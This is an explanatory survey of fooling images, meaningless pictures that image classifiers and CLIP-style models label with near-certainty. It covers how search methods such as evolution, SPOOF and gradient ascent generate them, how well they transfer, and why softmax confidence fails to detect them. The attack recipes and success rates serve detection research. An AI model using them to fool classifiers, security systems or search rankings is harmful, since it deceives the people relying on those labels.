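# Detecting images that neural classifiers label confidently but wrongly

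## What a fooling image is and what detecting one involves

A fooling image is a picture that an image classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, although people do not recognise any object of that class in it. Image classifiers sort pictures into named categories, and the ones discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. One fooling image consists of cross-hatched red lines on a white background. AlexNet, a network trained on about 1.3 million photographs, labels it "baseball" with at least 99.6% confidence. The lines look a little like the stitching on a baseball, but the picture contains no ball, and a person who had not heard the label would be unlikely to think of one.

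Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced the pattern with an automated search that kept whichever random changes raised AlexNet's confidence. They made similar patterns for starfish, remote controls and many other classes, though they had hoped the search would produce pictures that people could recognise too. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, also got confident labels for meaningless images from ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, two newer networks of quite different design. Detecting a fooling image means catching it before a person or another program relies on the label.

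Most of the experiments use one of three image collections:

- **ImageNet**, in the version that serves for an annual competition, holds photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each carries one of 1,000 labels, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, chose the categories so that none contains another.
- **MNIST** holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
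- **CIFAR-10** holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, frog and truck.

### From pixels to probabilities

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers. AlexNet takes 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or about 155,000 numbers. The network combines these numbers layer by layer, using weights learned in training, until one number per class remains. These final numbers are the class scores, or logits, which have no fixed scale and can be negative. Together, an image's class scores form its activation vector.

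A final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for $N$ classes are $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, which is the figure behind the 99.6% for the baseball pattern.

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first score from 2 to 7 increases its probability to 99.7%. With 1,000 classes, a class that scores 11.5 points above 999 tied others gets 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, identify softmax's use of the exponential function as a source of overconfident predictions, because the function grows so steeply that small additions to the scores can change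 the probabilities a great deal.

The softmax formula also discards the overall level of the scores, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image with low scores for every class can have the same softmax confidence as an image with high scores.

The probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes, with none set aside for "none of these", so the classifier picks a listed class for any input. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call the idea behind this design the closed-set assumption, meaning that every image the classifier meets will belong to one of the classes it learned. Their example is a diagnostic tool that knows five skin conditions and must label a sixth as one of the five. In CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky, who helped collect it, the truck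 class holds only big trucks and the automobile class holds sedans and SUVs. A pickup truck belongs to neither, but a CIFAR-10 classifier will still give it one of the ten labels.

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to assign every image to one of them, but it can do so with low confidence. For a nonsense image, a 1,000-class network could give every class about 0.1%, though this seldom happens in practice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST digits, its softmax confidence averaged 91%.

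### Other images that classifiers get wrong

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe "rubbish class" examples, which are degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. They credit Nguyen and colleagues with making this older concept popular again under the name "fooling images". They say that a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each class should give values close to zero for all classes on such an input, while a classifier with a softmax should give them nearly equal probabilities. The traditional remedy was to add an extra output to the network for rubbish.

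Later authors often treat "fooling image" and "rubbish example" as synonyms, as *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) does, but the terms differ slightly in emphasis. A rubbish example counts if the network confidently puts it in any class, while Nguyen and colleagues wanted an image for each particular class, which Goodfellow and colleagues regard as harder.

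Fooling images are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are natural images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them while people still see the original object. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains the standard illustration for general readers. A network labels a photograph of a panda as a panda with 60% confidence. After a change too small for anyone to see, it labels the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

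A classifier should label the altered panda correctly, since the right answer is one of its 1,000 classes. Goodfellow argues that refusing to classify an adversarial example is better than getting it wrong but still unsatisfying, because people have no trouble with the picture. The classifier should reject the baseball pattern, which belongs to none of the classes. Gupta and colleagues consider fooling images in some respects the worse failure, because they can be almost empty and still get a near-certain label, whereas adversarial examples at least start from natural pictures.

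Open-set images are ordinary photographs of things that belong to none of the trained classes, such as the pickup truck. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a photograph of rocks that an ImageNet network labels as a baseball. A detector should reject these images too. But nobody designed them to score highly, so the network is sometimes less confident about them, and people can easily say what they show.

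Classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, where the object is one of the classes they know and nobody has tampered with the photograph. AlexNet's top guess is wrong for 42.6% of ImageNet's validation images, which are photographs kept out of training. Its confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found a median of 33.7% for wrong guesses and 86.7% for right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat predicting such errors as a separate problem from out-of-distribution detection, the task of determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. They use softmax confidence as the score for both, because misclassified and out-of-distribution images both tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones. But mistakes don't always get low confidence. Their MNIST classifier got only 1.69% of the digits wrong, but its average confidence on those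 errors was 86%.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes images that fall between these groups. Borji starts with a photograph that a network classifies correctly and adds heavy, visible noise, using an algorithm to adjust the noise so that the network keeps its original label at close to 100% confidence. At the strongest setting on CIFAR-10, a second network that wasn't used to make the noise classified only about 49% of the images correctly, and a pilot with five people also found a gap between human and machine. The label is correct for the original photograph, but the result is a fooling image to a viewer who sees only the noisy version. A detector also receives only the noisy version, so it has good reason to reject it.

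### Patterns that people can name after all

The definition depends on what people recognise, which is not always clear-cut. Nguyen and colleagues noted that some of their evolved patterns resemble the target class once the viewer knows what it is. Their examples include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a monarch butterfly.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how well people could identify the network's labels. They showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns, one at a time, each with two labels: the network's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. People picked the label they thought the machine had given and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The effect persisted in a further experiment that did not ask people to imitate a machine. Participants were simply asked "What is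 this?", with all 48 labels on the screen, and 90% of them matched the network more often than chance would predict.

That last figure is easy to misread because guessing gives one match on average with 48 images and 48 labels, so two matches count as above chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found average agreement of about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. In the two experiments that offered all 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half or more of the images.

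Agreement also varied widely between images. In the version where people guessed the machine's label, agreement was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images, while a few images, such as the chain-link fence, simply depict their class. Dujmović and colleagues then tested ten of the patterns with alternative labels that shared some visible feature with the picture. For example, the network labels a pattern with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 28.5% with these alternatives, compared with 49.8% with random ones and 25% expected by chance.

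So most of these patterns contain a hint, such as a colour or a curve, that would fit many classes. The hint is enough for people to pick the label over a random alternative, but far too little for them to name the object. The patterns are "unrecognisable" in the sense that people cannot identify them before hearing the label. People can recognise the fence, so it falls outside the definition even though the same search produced both it and the baseball. Researchers usually assemble fooling images by running such a search and keeping what scores highly, so a detector that accepts the fence is marked wrong even though people agree with the label. Bendale and Boult, who built a detector called OpenMax, hoped that people would also support the label of any generated image that passed it.

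### A score and a threshold

A detector reduces each image $x$ to a single number, its score $s(x)$, and compares that number with a rejection threshold $\theta$. In the form that Bahavan and colleagues use, a high score means a familiar-looking image:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable class} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } s(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

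Some papers, such as *Open Horizons* (2025), reverse the scale so that a high score marks a suspicious image. This makes no substantive difference, but comparing numbers from different papers requires knowing which direction each one uses. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Other scores use more of the network's output, as OpenMax does with the activation vector.

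A detector can accept a fooling image or reject a real one. Raising the threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common. This trade-off is poor for AlexNet when softmax confidence is the score. The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved in the style of the baseball had a median confidence of 88.1%, compared with 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. A threshold of 86.7% would therefore reject half of those photographs and still accept more than half of the fooling patterns.

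Real images are plentiful, so researchers usually choose a threshold by fixing the rate of the second error, rejecting a real image, in advance. Borji, for instance, sets each detector to reject 5% of clean images and then counts how many manipulated ones it catches. The first error, accepting a fooling image, is harder to plan for because, as Bendale and Boult point out, the right threshold depends on the unknown inputs that will eventually arrive. Researchers therefore often report results over a range of thresholds, or use a summary such as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fooling image as more suspicious than a random real one.

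The harm from a false acceptance depends on where the classifier is used. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that an intruder might get past a security system by presenting white noise in place of a face, fingerprint or voice, and that bystanders might not realise anyone was attempting a break-in. They also worried about search engines that rank pages by their images, because a background pattern that visitors never notice could make a page appear to be about a different topic. They did not test either attack on a working system.

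In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) showed a closely related failure in CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, using free text instead of a closed list of classes. They optimised a single meaningless image against the titles of ten famous artworks. CLIP gave the real works scores between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, but gave the meaningless image 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten. If an image collection contained it, a search for the *Mona Lisa* or *Guernica* would probably return it as the top result.

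## How fooling images are made and how often they succeed

Programs that search for fooling images differ mainly in how they represent an image, how many images they try and how much access to the network they need. Some use only the probabilities the network returns. Others need its weights, which an attacker has only if the network is public or has leaked.

### Evolution and gradient ascent

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their images with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, changes it randomly and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the best for another, and a single run produces images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

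The experiments used two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores the colour of every pixel separately, with one grey value for each of 784 pixels on MNIST and three numbers for each of 65,536 pixels on ImageNet. The search starts from random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing at every mutation, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. Most of the results look like television static.

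The other encoding, which produced the baseball pattern, uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The program draws a picture by running the CPPN once for each pixel. The CPPN's nodes compute simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. Feeding the horizontal coordinate into a Gaussian makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and feeding the vertical one into a sine makes it repeat from top to bottom. Mutations alter the CPPN rather than individual pixels, so one mutation can change the whole image.

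CPPNs can also produce images that people recognise. On PicBreeder, a website where visitors choose which pictures survive, people had bred images that both they and AlexNet could name. The encoding alone therefore doesn't explain why the fooling images are unrecognisable. Those images were selected by a network's confidence rather than by human taste.

Gradient ascent needs the network's weights. The program calculates how the probability $p_k$ of the target class $k$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then moves all the pixels at once in the direction that raises it:

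$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\eta$ is the step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights instead of the image. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty on extreme pixel values made more of the target class visible and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

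On MNIST, the target was LeNet, a small network that misclassifies 0.94% of the digits. With the direct encoding, every evolutionary run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings.

Fooling the ImageNet classifier was harder. After 20,000 generations, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, though 45 classes reached at least 99%. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Separate runs produced different-looking patterns for the same class, so a detector can't work from a list of known fooling images.

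### What a larger search budget changes

The 2015 figures made AlexNet look fairly resistant to static. Gupta and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by rerunning both evolutionary methods. With the original settings, they got medians of 25.89% and 90.81%, close to the published ones. Those settings come to about 8,000 queries (images shown to the network) per class for the direct encoding and 2,000 for CPPNs. The researchers then ran a larger search with 50,000 queries for each method and a population of 1,000 images instead of 400.

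| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 2015 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, enlarged | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, 2015 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, enlarged | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |

The table gives median confidence over the 1,000 target classes. AlexNet's median for static rose from about 26% to 99.9%, so the low figure in 2015 was due in large part to stopping the search early. Similarly, a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, since the attacker may have stopped too soon.

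ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with both methods, although its medians were still high, at around 80%. ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three to fool with static, where even the 2015 settings gave 95%, but AlexNet was more vulnerable to CPPN patterns. Gupta and colleagues' claim that ViT-B/16 is the easiest to fool is therefore true only for static. They tested one trained copy of each design, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

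All three are standard pretrained networks from the torchvision library, with designs dating from 2012 to 2020. They are useful because so much earlier work used them or similar networks. They differ greatly from the frontier models of 2026, and these results don't measure how often fooling images succeed against those models.

### How few pixels are enough

In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) tested whether an image could fool a classifier without even a hint of the labelled object, such as a baseball's stitching. They used images of a single flat colour with a few altered pixels, which they call sparse fooling images. They also proved that such images exist for some simple classifiers under mild conditions.

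Their main method is differential evolution, which needs only the confidence scores. Each candidate is a list of $k$ pixels, with a position and a colour for each one. To propose a replacement, the program picks three other candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random and computes

$$v = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

The replacement is kept if the classifier assigns it higher confidence in the target class. With 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, making one image takes about 1.5 million queries.

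The CIFAR-10 attacks on three networks aimed at each of the ten classes from six background colours, giving 60 combinations. The table below counts the combinations in which average confidence reached 90%.

| Altered pixels (of 1,024) | VGG16 | NiN | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 39 | 22 | 13 |
| 25 | 37 | 34 | 21 |
| 125 | 43 | 45 | 34 |

Altering five pixels, half a percent of a CIFAR-10 image, raised VGG16's confidence that a plain black square was an "airplane" from 0% to 99%. On a black background, five pixels were enough for all ten classes. A few of the successes in the table needed no altered pixels, because VGG16 already labelled a plain red square an airplane with 97% confidence, and ResNet-50 labelled a plain green square an airplane with 99% confidence.

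Other backgrounds were harder. Differential evolution never got VGG16 above 0% for "car" on blue, even with 125 pixels. TheFAILURE was due to a weakness of the search, since a second method from Kumano and colleagues did produce blue "cars". That method uses the network's weights to find a sparse image whose activations deep in the network match those of a chosen photograph. It doesn't fix the number of altered pixels in advance, so it's unknown whether five would be enough. The same weakness probably explains the slight drop for VGG16 between 5 and 25 pixels, since extra pixels make the search harder.

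These CIFAR-10 networks were also rather weak classifiers, labeling 80% to 84% of real test images correctly, compared with 93.5% for the ResNet-18 that Borji used. The experiment doesn't show whether better-trained networks would resist sparse images more or less.

Kumano and colleagues suspected that max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image and discards its position within the patch, makes networks easier to fool. They trained two networks on MNIST that were identical except that only one used max pooling. For each digit on a black, grey and white background, they took the best of ten five-pixel images. The network with max pooling gave at least 99% confidence in 28 of the 30 cases, and the network without it did so in 13.

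CapsNet, a design meant to preserve information about position, never gave a sparse image more than 21% confidence on MNIST. Its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so some of the sparse images scored as high as a typical digit, and the low maximum does not show robustness.

On ImageNet, the sparse method produced almost no images that fooled ResNet-50 when it altered five pixels, about 0.01% of a 224 by 224 image, and searched for 500 rounds. A much longer search, using about 30 million queries, produced a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence.

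Fooling images were hardest to make for the dog and cat classes, as they had been with the CPPN patterns in 2015. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network may have learned dogs and cats more thoroughly because ImageNet has so many photographs of them. Alternatively, the softmax may be responsible, because a pattern that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise the score for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and the two classes then split the probability. Kumano and colleagues lean towards the softmax explanation. If they are right, an image classified as one breed with modest confidence can also have high scores for several other dog classes, which a detector would find only by checking all the class scores.

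### SPOOF and its results on ImageNet

SPOOF, the method that Gupta and colleagues introduced, also starts from a blank image but sets no limit on the number of altered pixels. It is about as simple as an attack can be:

1. Start with a black image and choose a target class.
2. Pick one pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and set that channel to a random value.
3. Show the image to the network. Keep the change if confidence in the target class has gone up, and undo it otherwise.
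4. Repeat until 50,000 queries are used up.

There is no population of images to manage and no access to the weights. The results for the unmodified networks were as follows.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

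On ResNet-50, SPOOF changed 1.25% of the pixels, or about 630, more than a hundred times the five that Kumano and colleagues allowed. It also used fewer queries than their test, which took about 250,000 per image. The five-pixel limit therefore seems to explain why sparse images rarely succeeded on ImageNet in that test, and the networks offer little protection against an attacker who can change 1.25% of the pixels.

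The column for classes fooled evidently includes classes where confidence was well short of certainty. With the 2015 settings, the direct encoding counts as fooling AlexNet for 65.4% of classes, although the median confidence was only 25.89%. On AlexNet and ResNet-50, most classes end up near 100% confidence, but a minority stay low enough to pull the mean down to between 75% and 80%. A plain confidence threshold would catch many of those. ViT-B/16 has hardly any such low-confidence classes, and half of its classes had passed 95% after 13,700 queries, roughly a quarter of the budget.

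SPOOF's performance also depended on the starting image. It worked best from a black image, took somewhat longer from a white one, and did worst from random noise. With noise, ResNet-50 was very hard to fool, and ViT-B/16 was still the easiest. On MNIST, SPOOF reached 99.68% against LeNet after changing about a fifth of the pixels.

Attackers need little computing time to make fooling images. On an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, SPOOF took 12 minutes to generate images for all 1,000 classes against AlexNet and about 100 minutes against ViT-B/16. The enlarged CPPN search took more than three days for each network. Anyone who wants to test a detector or get past it can therefore generate thousands of new fooling images.

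### Showing one network's images to another

An attacker who can't query the target network can build images on a different one, and these may also fool the target. To measure how often this happens with CPPN images, Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved images on each copy and tested them on the other. On ImageNet, the other copy gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. On MNIST, the figure was 46.0%.

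Confidence transferred less well between the two copies. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images. When the copies agreed on a label, the one that had guided the search was nearly always more confident. Agreement was also lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate network of the same period, and GoogLeNet gave the intended label to 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet.

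Given these figures, a simple detector could run two networks and reject any image unless both give it the same label with high confidence. This would stop most images evolved to fool one of the networks, but it would also reject many real photographs, because AlexNet's median confidence on ImageNet validation images is only 60.3%.

An attacker can also target several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, the median of this average was 65.2%. Fooling all three networks was harder than fooling one, but 231 of the 1,000 classes still had an image with an average of at least 90%. For such an image, each network's confidence was at least 70%, since none can exceed 100%.

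Fooling images transferred between the CIFAR-10 networks mostly in one direction. Kumano and colleagues tested five-pixel images that the network they were made for classified with at least 90% confidence. VGG16 also classified 45% of the images made for ResNet-50 with at least 90% confidence, but ResNet-50 did so for only 9% of those made for VGG16. Images that fool a more resistant network seem to fool a weaker one more often than the reverse.

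Borji adds heavy noise to photographs in a way that leaves the attacked network still labeling them correctly. Other networks are less likely to keep those labels when the pictures are complex. A second network kept the original label for about 97% of the noised images on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. On ten ImageNet classes, VGG-16 kept it for 10% of the images made on ResNet-152, and for almost none when the noise was stronger. Some labels may have survived more because of what was left of the photograph than because of the noise, so the noise itself may transfer even less than these figures suggest.

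### Image-text models

CLIP, the model that rates how well a caption fits a picture, gives no softmax confidence of the usual kind. It turns the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another, and rates the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect match would score 1, but a photograph and a fitting caption typically reach only about 0.3. Freiberger and colleagues reasoned that if real photographs stop at 0.3, an image unlike any photograph might score higher, and for many captions at once. For a set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ they looked for the image $x$ that maximises the worst of its scores:

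$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k)$$

Here $s(x, c_k)$ is the cosine score for caption $c_k$. Maximising the average might have produced an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest poorly.

Freiberger and colleagues searched for fooling images in three ways. The first, gradient ascent from a random image, needs the classifier's weights and gave the highest scores. The second needs only the classifier's scores. It evolves a compressed description of an image, which part of an image generator then expands into pixels, and it used about 1.4 million queries for one ImageNet image. The third starts from a photograph and changes each colour value by at most 15 out of 255. People can still see what the photograph shows, so the results are closer to adversarial examples, though Freiberger and colleagues call the results of all three methods fooling images.

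The researchers optimised a single image for 25 ImageNet classes and measured the share of real validation photographs of those classes that it outscored. The share was 99.9% for gradient ascent, 97.9% for the search without weights and 99.8% for the altered photograph. The images also outscored between 74% and 89% of the real photographs in the other 975 classes, for which they had not been optimised. Related terms explain at least part of this, since an image optimised for half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument" scored nearly as well on the other half.

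BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general kind, were also vulnerable. Images from the altered-photograph method clearly beat real photographs on both models, but only matched them on a version of CLIP with an older type of image network.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) measures how one planted image, called an adversarial hub, affects search results. Each hub was optimised on 100 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For most of the models tested, the hub's median rank was first, ahead of the pictures that matched the query. The operator might not notice the hub from the usual quality figures. With ImageBind, one of the models, the right picture was among the top ten results for 81.0% of queries before the hub was added and 79.8% afterwards.

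*FoCLIP* (2025), another paper on CLIP, uses the term "fooling images" differently, for images that raise CLIP's score for a target text by 27.3% on average while still looking good. A detector for unrecognisable images would not be expected to flag them.

### Deployed services

The evidence on commercial services also mostly concerns altered photographs. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs misled both image search services and large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. One model described an altered photograph of a spider in its web as a hen with a web digitally laid over it. The mention of a web suggests that the model still detected part of the original scene.

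In a 2023 test, researchers sent images that people can't recognise to Google's Cloud Vision API, a commercial service that labels pictures. They had no access to Google's network, so they built the images using four public networks together. They started with a plain black, plain white or random-noise picture and changed each colour value by at most 32 out of 255. At each step, the program randomly resized and padded the picture to keep the result from depending too closely on any one network.

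They first checked transfer among the public networks by building images on three and testing them on the fourth. Images that started from black fooled the fourth network 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 8.2% for images that started from uniform noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely. The contrast was sharper on Google's service, which recognised the target in 63.4% of the images that started from black and 51.2% of those that started from white, but only 0.2% of those that started from uniform noise.

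These rates aren't comparable with the ones for SPOOF or the CPPN patterns. The researchers call an image a "fooling example" if a network recognises it and people can't, even if the network isn't nearly certain. They assumed that people couldn't recognise the images because each differed so little from the blank or noisy image it started as. The service returns up to ten labels per picture, and one label with a meaning close to the target was enough for a success, so "Animal" counted for an image aimed at "shark". Some hits were much more specific, such as "Teddy bear" at a confidence of 0.73 for an image that started out white and "Hammer" at 0.81 for one that started out black.

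## Why high confidence does not show that an image is familiar

Evolution, gradient ascent and SPOOF's one-pixel changes are very different methods, but all of them produce meaningless images that classifiers label with high confidence. The cause is therefore probably the softmax confidence score itself, which compares the listed classes with one another and does not measure how much the image resembles the training photographs.

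### What the softmax leaves out

The softmax uses only the differences between class scores. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph scores of 10, 2 and 1, and gives a nonsense pattern scores of 0, −8 and −9. In both cases the first class leads the others by 8 and 9 points, so

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{2} + e^{1}} = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-8} + e^{-9}} \approx 99.95\%$$

The top scores differ by 10 points, but the two confidences are identical, so confidence leaves out information that would be useful to a detector. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports average class scores for ResNet-50 and two versions of CLIP. Familiar images tend to have a higher top score and lower scores for the remaining classes than unfamiliar images do.

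Confidence also rises when the rival scores fall. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 42%. Lowering only the other two scores, to −6 and −7, raises that probability to 99.95%. Bendale and Boult suspect that many fooling images get high confidence this way, because they found large areas of very low scores in the activation vectors of such images. Other unfamiliar images tend to have raised rival scores instead, so a detector that looks for raised rival scores might accept a fooling image.

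When confidence is close to 100%, it hardly changes with the scores. If $p$ is the confidence, its rate of change with the winning score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.0005 at 99.95%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that two inputs with more than 99% confidence can have practically the same confidence even if one is ten times as far as the other from the decision boundary, where two classes tie.

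Some information is lost even before the softmax. ResNet-50 represents each image as 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into 1,000 class scores. Because there are more features than scores, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out one more direction, in which a change raises every score equally and so leaves the softmax output unchanged.

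Researchers found that the directions with little or no effect on the scores separated familiar images from very different ones better than the full set of features did. Their explanation is that training pushes the features of every image, familiar or not, towards the known classes, but leaves the ignored directions largely unchanged. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) contains a matching proof that if two groups of images differ mainly in features that the last layer nearly ignores, their softmax confidences will be almost the same.

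### Confident labels far from any photograph

A detector could recover the overall level of the class scores by using the raw scores. That would help only if unfamiliar images got low scores, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. Training adjusts a network to separate the known classes from each other, which divides the whole space of possible images among those classes, including the parts that contain no photographs.

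Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. An airplane looks like neither, but the classifier may still label it confidently if it has a feature that separates cats from dogs. High confidence means that the classifier scores one label well above the other, which can happen even when neither label fits.

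Networks can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is rightly unsure which label to choose, even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on uncertainty separated these from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Networks were as confident about close-up photographs of striped textures as about real ImageNet images, and detection of the textures was close to chance. Many CPPN patterns are also regular and repetitive, so the same weakness may contribute to networks' confidence in them.

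More training data doesn't necessarily help. Some detectors estimate how unsure the network is about its own weights, assuming that this uncertainty is higher for images unlike the training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows and would vanish with unlimited data, although unfamiliar images would still exist. In their test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, such a detector got worse as they added training images. Their argument shows that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but confidence may still be useful. They acknowledge that the methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks.

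The classes also receive very unequal shares of the space. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a way to sample a network's outputs over all possible images. Both networks they tested on a two-class task gave most unrecognisable images very negative scores, meaning near-certainty in one of the two classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a similar bias in how networks label random noise. Of the noise images that fooled one MNIST network, 45.3% were labelled "5" and none "8". Of those that fooled a CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% were labelled "frog" and none "airplane" or "truck". An attacker may therefore need only noise if any label will do, but has to search for an image that is labelled "8".

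### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues trace the confident mistakes to the way networks add up their inputs. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results, which gives $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w \cdot \eta$. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

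$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \, m \, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change does not depend on the size of the image, but the total effect grows with $n$. If $m$ is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the changes add up to 0.03 points on an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, and 6 points on an image of AlexNet's size, which has about 155,000.

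An adversarial example has to stay close to a photograph, but a fooling image doesn't, so each of its pixel values can move across its whole range. As an input moves farther from the training data, a linear model's scores keep growing and its predictions become more extreme. Modern networks aren't linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%.

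| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate output per class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, with no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression, which has no depth, still failed on most of the noise, so depth alone can't be the cause. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs reduced the errors, but most remained. The radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near points it has learned, made no errors.

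The noise was an extreme test, however. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and about two thirds of the values in standard Gaussian noise fall outside that range, so these inputs weren't valid images. On CIFAR-10, one step along the gradient turned Gaussian noise into an image with at least 50% confidence in a chosen class in 75.3% of attempts. That fits a nearly linear response, since a gradient measured at one point predicts the response well some distance away only if the response is roughly straight.

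Two papers dispute the linearity argument as an account of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a toy problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because following the gradient produces genuine images of the other class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's linear behaviour changes along a line between two images. It changed more often on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction, whereas under the linearity argument it should hardly change. Both objections concern small steps away from a photograph, so they do not settle what happens to the scores much farther out, which is what matters for fooling images.

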